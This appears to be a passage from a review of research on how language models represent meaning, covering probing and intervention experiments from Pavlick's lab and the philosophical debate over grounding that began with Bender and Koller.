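Their method trains a linear probe with weights *W* and projects the vectors onto the space where *W* always gives zero. Since the same information may lie along several directions, the method then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

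In its final layer, BERT correctly identified 94 per cent of the words it could see. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about twelve broad parts of speech, it identified 62 per cent, against 90 per cent for the random control. BERT's word predictions therefore depended on this information, or on something closely tied to it. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made no difference, although a probe could find the beginnings with 85 per cent accuracy. The researchers suggested that BERT had already used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

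Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a probe can succeed by finding information that doesn't affect the output. The method can also cause damage unrelated to the property being removed. To remove grammatical dependencies, the researchers had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which left BERT with 7 per cent accuracy. Deleting 738 random directions left it with 12 per cent, so most of the loss came from the number of directions deleted.

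### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used the same removal method but required a model to pass several tests before crediting it with a concept. They borrowed the name from software engineering, where a unit test checks one required behaviour of a program.

They worked with images because they could control what each one contained. The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the vectors that five image models produced. Separate probes detected the individual features.

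The researchers tested behaviour first, and the classifiers named about 98 per cent of new images correctly. The researchers then made the task harder by giving each class its own colour in 99 per cent of the training images. On test images that broke this link, the three models pretrained on large image collections still got about 75 per cent right, compared with under 6 per cent for guessing.

Lovering and Pavlick next tested whether one probe could recognise a feature wherever it occurred. A probe that had learned "horizontal" only from clean-edged ovals had to find it in images with other shapes and edges. It succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, and did better after training on more varied classes. They also found that they could largely remove the layout from a vector without destroying the shape or the edge.

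Every model failed the last test, which checked whether the part of the vector where the probe had found layout caused the classifier's decisions. With that part removed, the classifier should have confused a dax with any class that differs from it only in layout, but it still told them apart. It was apparently using a different part of the vector.

However, the removal method may have caused this failure. Lovering and Pavlick reported results after one round of removal, and further rounds damaged every feature. They therefore attributed the failure to the whole system, including their tools, and thought better tools might reverse it. They also considered whether the models recognise the features in early layers and combine them in later ones. The features did appear before the classes, but an error about a feature in a given image mostly did not predict the corresponding error about the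 image's class.

The same combination of tests worked less neatly on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They chose nine patterns that people teach to beginners and trained probes on the network for each one. One pattern is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two ways to connect, so that blocking one leaves the other open. To test play, they set up boards that the program could win only by using a helpful pattern such as the bridge. Other patterns mark cells not worth filling, and for these they checked whether the program left the cells empty.

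Probe accuracy and play both improved during training, but play improved first. The search apparently found the patterns, and the network learned them later as it was trained to predict the search's choices. A researcher who tested only the finished program would find both measures high, and might wrongly conclude that the program learned to use bridges because the network already represented them.

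Lovering and colleagues did not alter the network's representation of a pattern to see whether play got worse, and left that test for future work. Their experiment therefore could not have found a causal link, so Pavlick's remark that the lab found no evidence of one is not evidence against it.

In *Break It Down*, from 2023, Lepori, Thomas Serre and Pavlick deleted weights from the network itself, whereas the earlier work had deleted directions from its vectors. Some of their tasks combined two judgements about a picture, such as whether one shape lies inside another and whether the shapes touch. For each judgement, they searched for a subnetwork, a small set of weights that could make that judgement on its own. They then deleted the subnetwork from the full model and tested both judgements again. Often the model lost one and kept the other. Removing a part had changed the behaviour that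 depended on it, which is close to what the experiments on image classifiers had failed to show. The subnetworks did not always separate this cleanly, and the researchers had to decide in advance which judgements to look for.

### Adding a vector

Jack Merullo's work traced individual answers through a model. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its final vector with a stored vector for that word. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the same comparison to vectors from earlier layers to see which word the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

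The models received one worked example and then a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" For many layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" stood out among the possible answers. Then "Poland" became the top-ranked word, and about two-thirds of the way through the network "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it. Similar stages appeared in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters when the task was to capitalise a word or put a verb in the past tense.

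The switch usually happened at a feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. It adds its output *o* to the current vector *x*, giving *x* + *o*. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers saved the *o* that had turned Poland into Warsaw and inserted it while the model was processing the meaningless repeated list "table mug free China". The list doesn't mention capitals, but the model's ranking of "Beijing" rose sharply. The same vector worked for other countries. This resembles a well-known property of older, fixed word vectors, in which the step from Poland to Warsaw is roughly the step from China to Beijing.

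On average, the correct capital city rose from about tenth place to third. The correct answer ranked first in 21 per cent of cases for capital cities, 54 per cent for capital letters and 8 per cent for past tenses. For 37 per cent of countries the insertion had no real effect, perhaps because the model had not learned the capital well. The mechanism appeared only in one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. When the answer was already in the prompt, the models could still give it without many of their feed-forward networks, which suggests that they copy answers by other means.

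The stages appeared in models of a range of sizes, but the detailed insertion experiments used GPT-2 Medium. In the larger GPT-J, insertion had a strong effect for capital letters but a weaker one for the other two tasks. There is therefore much less evidence that very large models add a reusable "capital of" vector than that they pass through similar stages.

### Scaling an attention head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested whether models would answer with a fact remembered from training or a false one given in the prompt. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. Models were more likely to give the remembered capital when the country was common in their training data,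 and larger models gave the remembered capital more often.

To find out what decided between the answers, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. If *a* is the vector that a head adds, and *u* is the vector the model uses to score a word, the head's preference for London is

*a* · *u*(London) − *a* · *u*(Warsaw)

A negative result means the head favours Warsaw. Pythia-1.4b has 384 heads, and one consistently favoured the remembered capital. Multiplying the information this head carries by −0.7 made the model give the answer from the prompt 88 per cent of the time and the remembered one 4 per cent.

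A multiplier of −0.7 reverses the head's effect, so a head that normally makes the answer Warsaw more likely now makes it less likely. The result shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it alone determines the answer in an unaltered model. Yu and colleagues warned that the head might have other functions and that other heads might share this one. Getting the model to favor its memorized answer was harder, and they reported that the method did not necessarily work well on other kinds of facts.

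### Whether local findings generalise

As that warning suggests, the main objection to this research is that its experiments are narrow. Questions about world capitals each have one short answer, and a component that matters for them may matter much less elsewhere. Narrow experiments can also miss mechanisms that work alongside the one they find. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) looked at more of the model at once and found that several separate mechanisms contribute to the recall of one fact. None was enough by itself, but their combined contributions produced the right answer. On this account, a single vector or head may be only part of the process.

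Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested whether Merullo's account would hold for prompts with no worked example, or with several. They studied models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that the final layer consistently suppressed the correct answer. Merullo and his co-authors had described the last layers as a stage where the top word no longer changes. The two findings are compatible, since an answer can lose some of its lead and still rank first, but the last layers evidently do more than the first account implied.

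Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick replied to the worry about small tasks in another 2023 paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Other researchers had already traced the circuit, the set of cooperating components, that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Merullo and his co-authors found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They then examined a task that looks quite different, naming the colour of one object in a list, and found that the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads.

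They used the overlap to predict how the model's errors on the colour questions could be corrected. Some heads that help with the names were not acting the same way on the colour questions. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in the names task raised accuracy on the colour questions from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the overlap alone, because the researchers used their knowledge of one circuit to repair another. Still, both tasks consist of picking the right word out of several in the prompt, so the reuse may not extend to other kinds of task.

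*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a practical problem. Models often answer a factual question correctly in English but wrongly in a language with less training data. The study found that models tend to recall the answer through the mechanism they use for English and then translate it. Some errors arose because the model didn't properly engage that mechanism, and others because it recalled the right answer but mistranslated it. Adding two vectors, one to correct each problem, raised accuracy by more than 35 per cent in the language where models had done worst. The vectors were not specific to a language or dataset, so this is the lab's best evidence that a local repair can work in new cases, although all of those cases involve recalling facts.

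## The debate about meaning, 2020 to 2026

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that models trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and they drew on some of Pavlick's results. *Climbing towards NLU* cited the edge-probing study as evidence that such models learn some of the structure of language, and HANS as evidence that their apparent reasoning can come from shortcuts. But Bender and Koller argued mainly on theoretical grounds that no amount of text by itself could teach a system meaning.

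### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* between the set of expressions *E* and the set of communicative intents *I*. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the speaker's wish for somebody to open a window. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. A language model, in their sense, is a system that learns only by predicting text. Its training data contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so they conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

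They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns alone. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus gives a passable reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

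The story is no longer accurate as a prediction of how language models behave. GPT-2 answered the bear message with "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas the chatbots of 2026 give sensible advice. But those chatbots were trained on a great deal of text about bears, and most have learned from more than text prediction, for example from images or from people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accepted that such data could teach a system some meaning, so the success of current chatbots doesn't refute their argument about text alone.

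### What counts as meaning

Bender and Koller thanked Pavlick, among others, for discussing their paper with them. Her first long answer was a review of the evidence, *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (2021). She pointed out that linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have no agreed definition of semantic structure, so studies differ in what they accept as evidence of it. She judged that the models of the time handled word meanings well but combined them poorly. In another researcher's tests, BERT always ranked "bird" above words like "tree" after "a robin is a", but it also produced "bird" after "a robin is not a". Pavlick thought BERT had probably related robins to birds correctly but went wrong in turning this knowledge into answers. She also named grounding, the link between words and things outside language, as a priority for future work.

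By 2023, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick was arguing that models trained on text alone can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning. She called this the minority opinion among researchers closest to the question, and chose to defend it with the stated aim of showing that the question was still open.

Pavlick separated the claim that meaning requires communicative intent from the claim that it requires a link to things in the world, though critics often combine the two. Against the first, she argued that people use symbols to think as well as to talk. Somebody might invent a notation to solve a problem and never show it to anyone, yet the symbols would still mean something. An alternative to the second is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word gets most or all of its meaning from its relations to other words and thoughts, including the inferences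 it supports. For example, "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" has a meaning although nobody can point to the baby.

If this theory is right, whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which researchers can investigate. Piantadosi and Hill had already defended a similar position in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that conceptual roles consist of relations between internal states, so meaning cannot be determined from a model's architecture.

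The other claim is that words need some connection to the world, such as perception. Even if they do, Pavlick argues, the connection can be indirect. Her readers never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but the name refers to a real person for them because they got it from someone who knew her. A model could likewise inherit the reference of "red" from people who have seen red things and written about them.

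This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reader who learns the name Jean Pavlick already knows from experience what a grandmother is, whereas a text-trained model would have to inherit every word. Pavlick also cites research showing that children blind from birth develop language much as sighted children do. Those children still have their other senses and people to talk to, so their case shows that language can develop without sight, which is a weaker conclusion than she needs.

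A model whose words were related to one another in all the right ways would have meaning under conceptual role semantics but not under Bender and Koller's definition. Experiments cannot determine which definition is right, but they can test whether a model's words are related in those ways.

### Fodor and the parts of a thought

Pavlick's essay also takes up an older objection, that neural networks lack symbols. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand others. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They attributed this to the two thoughts having the same parts in different roles.

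Pavlick turned this into a requirement that a system use the same representation of John whether he loves or is loved, the same representations of the two roles, and the same way of combining them. A network that stored the two sentences as unrelated wholes might answer every question about them correctly and still not meet this requirement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could in principle implement a symbolic system, so the dispute is over whether networks learn to do so from ordinary training. Pavlick cited the unit tests on image models as evidence that networks have separate, reusable concepts, and edge probing as evidence that they represent roles. She relied on interventions, including the lab's experiments with deleting subnetworks, as evidence that networks use such representations. She did not mention in her essay that every model in the unit tests failed the causal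 test. She did acknowledge that nobody had yet found comparable evidence for logical inference or for variable binding, the ability to keep track of what fills each slot in a rule. Her case was therefore stronger for concepts and roles than for the operations that combine them.

### Human judgements as the standard

A model that breaks a logical rule might still be a good model of people, who break such rules too. Pavlick's 2019 study with Tom Kwiatkowski found lasting disagreements between people over inferences. She cites it among the evidence that human inferences depend on content in ways that theories of composition struggle to explain. In her 2021 review she called it an open question whether human inference is systematic at all.

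This affects how to interpret tests built from artificial sentences. BERT handled negation poorly in sentences like "A robin is not a tree" but much better in ones like "most smokers find that quitting isn't very effective". Artificial sentences are better for detecting whether a model follows a general rule, though natural ones may be better for predicting whether it will agree with people. Lepori, Pavlick and their colleagues took the second approach in 2025 by comparing models' representations of possible and impossible events with human judgements of plausibility.

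Pointing out that people make errors too risks excusing any error a model makes. This defence holds only if people make the same errors, and finding that out requires data from people. The prompt studies had already shown how easily researchers can misjudge what people would do.

### Colours and directions

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether the relations between a model's words match the relations between the things they name. If they do, a few examples of what words refer to should let a text-trained model work out the rest, just as a person who learns which way is north also knows which way is south.

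The researchers represented directions as a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose position might be "left" or "northeast", and colours as the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. They gave GPT-3 examples of some words, such as north, east and northeast, and asked it for others, such as south or west. In the colour test, the prompt contained the six primary and secondary colours and 57 colours close to one of them, such as shades of red, and the model had to name colours far from that one, such as navy.

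GPT-3's training data probably included tables of colour codes. To control for memorisation, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space of colours, so that "red" had a different code but kept its distance from every other colour. They also rotated the compass directions and swapped pairs such as left and right. As a further control, they assigned words to positions at random, which destroyed the relations between them. A model that relied on memorised codes should do badly in the rotated worlds, while one that used relations should do as well there as in the true world, and badly in the random one.

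The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for words missing from its examples.

| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six spatial terms | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Eight compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| 367 colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

GPT-3 was often wrong, but rotation made almost no difference, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. Its mistakes were also sensible. It answered with a word from the right category 98 per cent of the time, and the colours it named were on average 96 units from the correct ones, compared with 175 for random colours. The four GPT-2 models, which were at least a hundred times smaller, never scored above 14 per cent in the true world.

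The scoring leaves room for doubt because Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name as correct, so "red" counted for "deep tuscan red". The prompt always included blue, so a model could get credit for "pastel blue" by copying the name of the nearest colour it had seen. That strategy would still work after rotation and fail in the random world, as GPT-3 did. Answering "north" for "northwest" would work the same way. Requiring exact matches lowered the scores but left the trends unchanged. The spatial terms avoid this problem, since none contains another, but GPT-3 beat guessing on them by only 12 points. Its score rose to 64 per cent when any of three answers could count as correct, but three different guesses among six words would include the right one half the time.

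Patel and Pavlick acknowledged that their worlds were made of text, and that codes and grids leave out much of what people see. Bender and Koller could also accept the result, since each example in the prompt pairs a word with a stand-in for what it names. The result does challenge assumptions about how much pairing a model needs once it has learned from text.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, an earlier study that Pavlick co-wrote with Abdou, Kulmizev and others in 2021, needed no examples in a prompt. It compared models' representations of colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two were similar overall, with exceptions for words like "orange" and "violet" that have other senses. In her 2023 essay Pavlick counted the exceptions in the models' favour, because the role of "orange" in language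 includes the fruit. That is reasonable, but if both matches and mismatches support the theory, it is harder to test unless researchers say in advance which mismatches they expect.

### From images to words

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller had imagined a system that learns from English text and, separately, from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The system then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They called the test ridiculous because nothing in the training could have taught the system which words go with which parts of a picture.

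*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image model trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures. BEIT turns an image into 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The researchers trained a single matrix *P* on captioned pictures to convert each image vector *h* into a vector *Ph* of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for a word. They left both models unchanged. GPT-J then received the converted vectors as if they were words and generated a description.

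Multiplying by a matrix can rotate, stretch or mix the numbers in a vector, but it cannot carry out the many steps needed to recognise an object. If such a simple conversion works, most of the necessary structure must already be present in the two models. GPT-J did produce relevant captions. With BEIT, it often identified the general kind of object but got the exact category wrong, for example by calling a tennis racket a baseball bat.

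Two other image models had been trained with some language, one to sort pictures into named categories and the other to match pictures with captions. All three models conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal is large, about equally well. The two trained with language were much better at conveying exact categories, such as hippo or elephant. With them, the system rivalled others whose makers had also trained the image model. Some of the agreement between images and words may therefore come from words that people had attached to the images.

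The captions used to train *P* are also the kind of link that Bender and Koller's thought experiment leaves out. For BEIT, *P* contains about four million adjustable numbers, so it can learn a good deal from the captions. GPT-J could also add details that did not come from the picture. After recognising a beach, for example, it might mention a sandcastle because sandcastles often come up in text about beaches. Merullo and colleagues thought this problem was limited, and their question-answering tests included a control model that had no access to the image.

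Useful captions are not enough to support Pavlick's argument. In her essay she looks for an isomorphism, a mapping that preserves every concept and every relation between concepts. If one existed, any computation on the grounded concepts would have an equivalent in the text-trained model. The mistakes with BEIT show that the captioning mapping loses distinctions people find obvious, though the loss may come from the image model.

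### Verbs and movement

Many verbs are hard to identify from a photograph, which can show a ball on a floor without showing whether it is rolling or sliding. In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) tested how much of a verb's meaning is present in movement alone. They simulated a hand moving objects around a room and recorded the hand's position and the object's position and rotation 60 times a second. Paid annotators watched 1.5-second clips and judged whether each of 24 verbs applied.

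The researchers trained a small network on recordings without labels or words to predict the next second of movement. They then froze the network and trained a probe for each verb. The probes scored 76.3 on mean average precision, which measures how well they ranked clips showing a verb above clips without it. Classifiers that used the raw positions and rotations scored 65.3, and random predictions scored 41.4. "Fall" was easy to identify even from the raw data, while "roll", "slide" and "throw" benefited from the network's training. "Drop" remained hard, perhaps because it depends on what the hand does to the object as well as on the object's descent.

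Learning to predict movement can produce many of the distinctions that English verbs make. But the network in this study was not a language model, and the probes still needed human labels to connect its vectors with verbs. The result could support the view that people learn verbs from experience of the world.

In the group's next experiment, *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2023) expected flat images to be worse than three-dimensional movement for telling verbs apart. Averaged over verbs, three-dimensional movement scored 70.0 and images 68.2, which was within the margin of error. Images were worse for "fall", where the object was sometimes hidden or hard to see, and better for "roll". Richer information about the world did not necessarily help, at least for 24 verbs in a simple simulation. Both versions used some information about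 the world, so the comparison does not show that text alone would have been enough.

Pavlick's lab had also tried to directly compare models with and without grounding, using language from cooking videos, and found no measurable difference. Pavlick declined to use this result to support her argument, because the researchers might have combined the video and the text badly.

Other researchers soon built on the colour and verb studies. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) used the behaviour of objects in a stacking task to ground nouns and adjectives as well as verbs. Patel and Pavlick had asked whether "left" helps a model with "right", whereas this study examined whether "sphere" helps with "round", which requires connecting a noun to an adjective.

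### Philosophical replies and newer experiments

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in April 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether the old problem of giving symbols meaning returns for networks that compute with vectors. They tie grounding to a system's learning history. On this view, a match between a model's colour words and the colour space would not be enough by itself, because how the match came about would also matter. They have since noted that language models have become more multimodal and more often work within systems that use tools. Newer models therefore have a different history from the GPT-3 that Patel and Pavlick tested.

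*Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, is more sceptical. It holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words with things through their senses and actions. It suggests that some of the apparent coherence of their output comes from constraints in language itself. The colour results would fit this explanation, since a model could learn the order of the colours from the way people write about them. Pavlick could agree with all of that and still differ from the paper, because she would add that the order of the colours may be a large part of what colour words mean.

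*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites Pavlick's essay, holds that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem. The problem, which Stevan Harnad set out in 1990, is like trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. If models do circumvent the problem, their fluency is not evidence that they have solved it.

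*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the research Pavlick had called for. It tracks a measure of grounding throughout a model's training and compares it with how often words occur together with tokens that stand for the environment. This comparison matters because, if the measure only reflected co-occurrence, a sceptic could use Bender and Koller's argument to say that the model had just learned another pattern of form.
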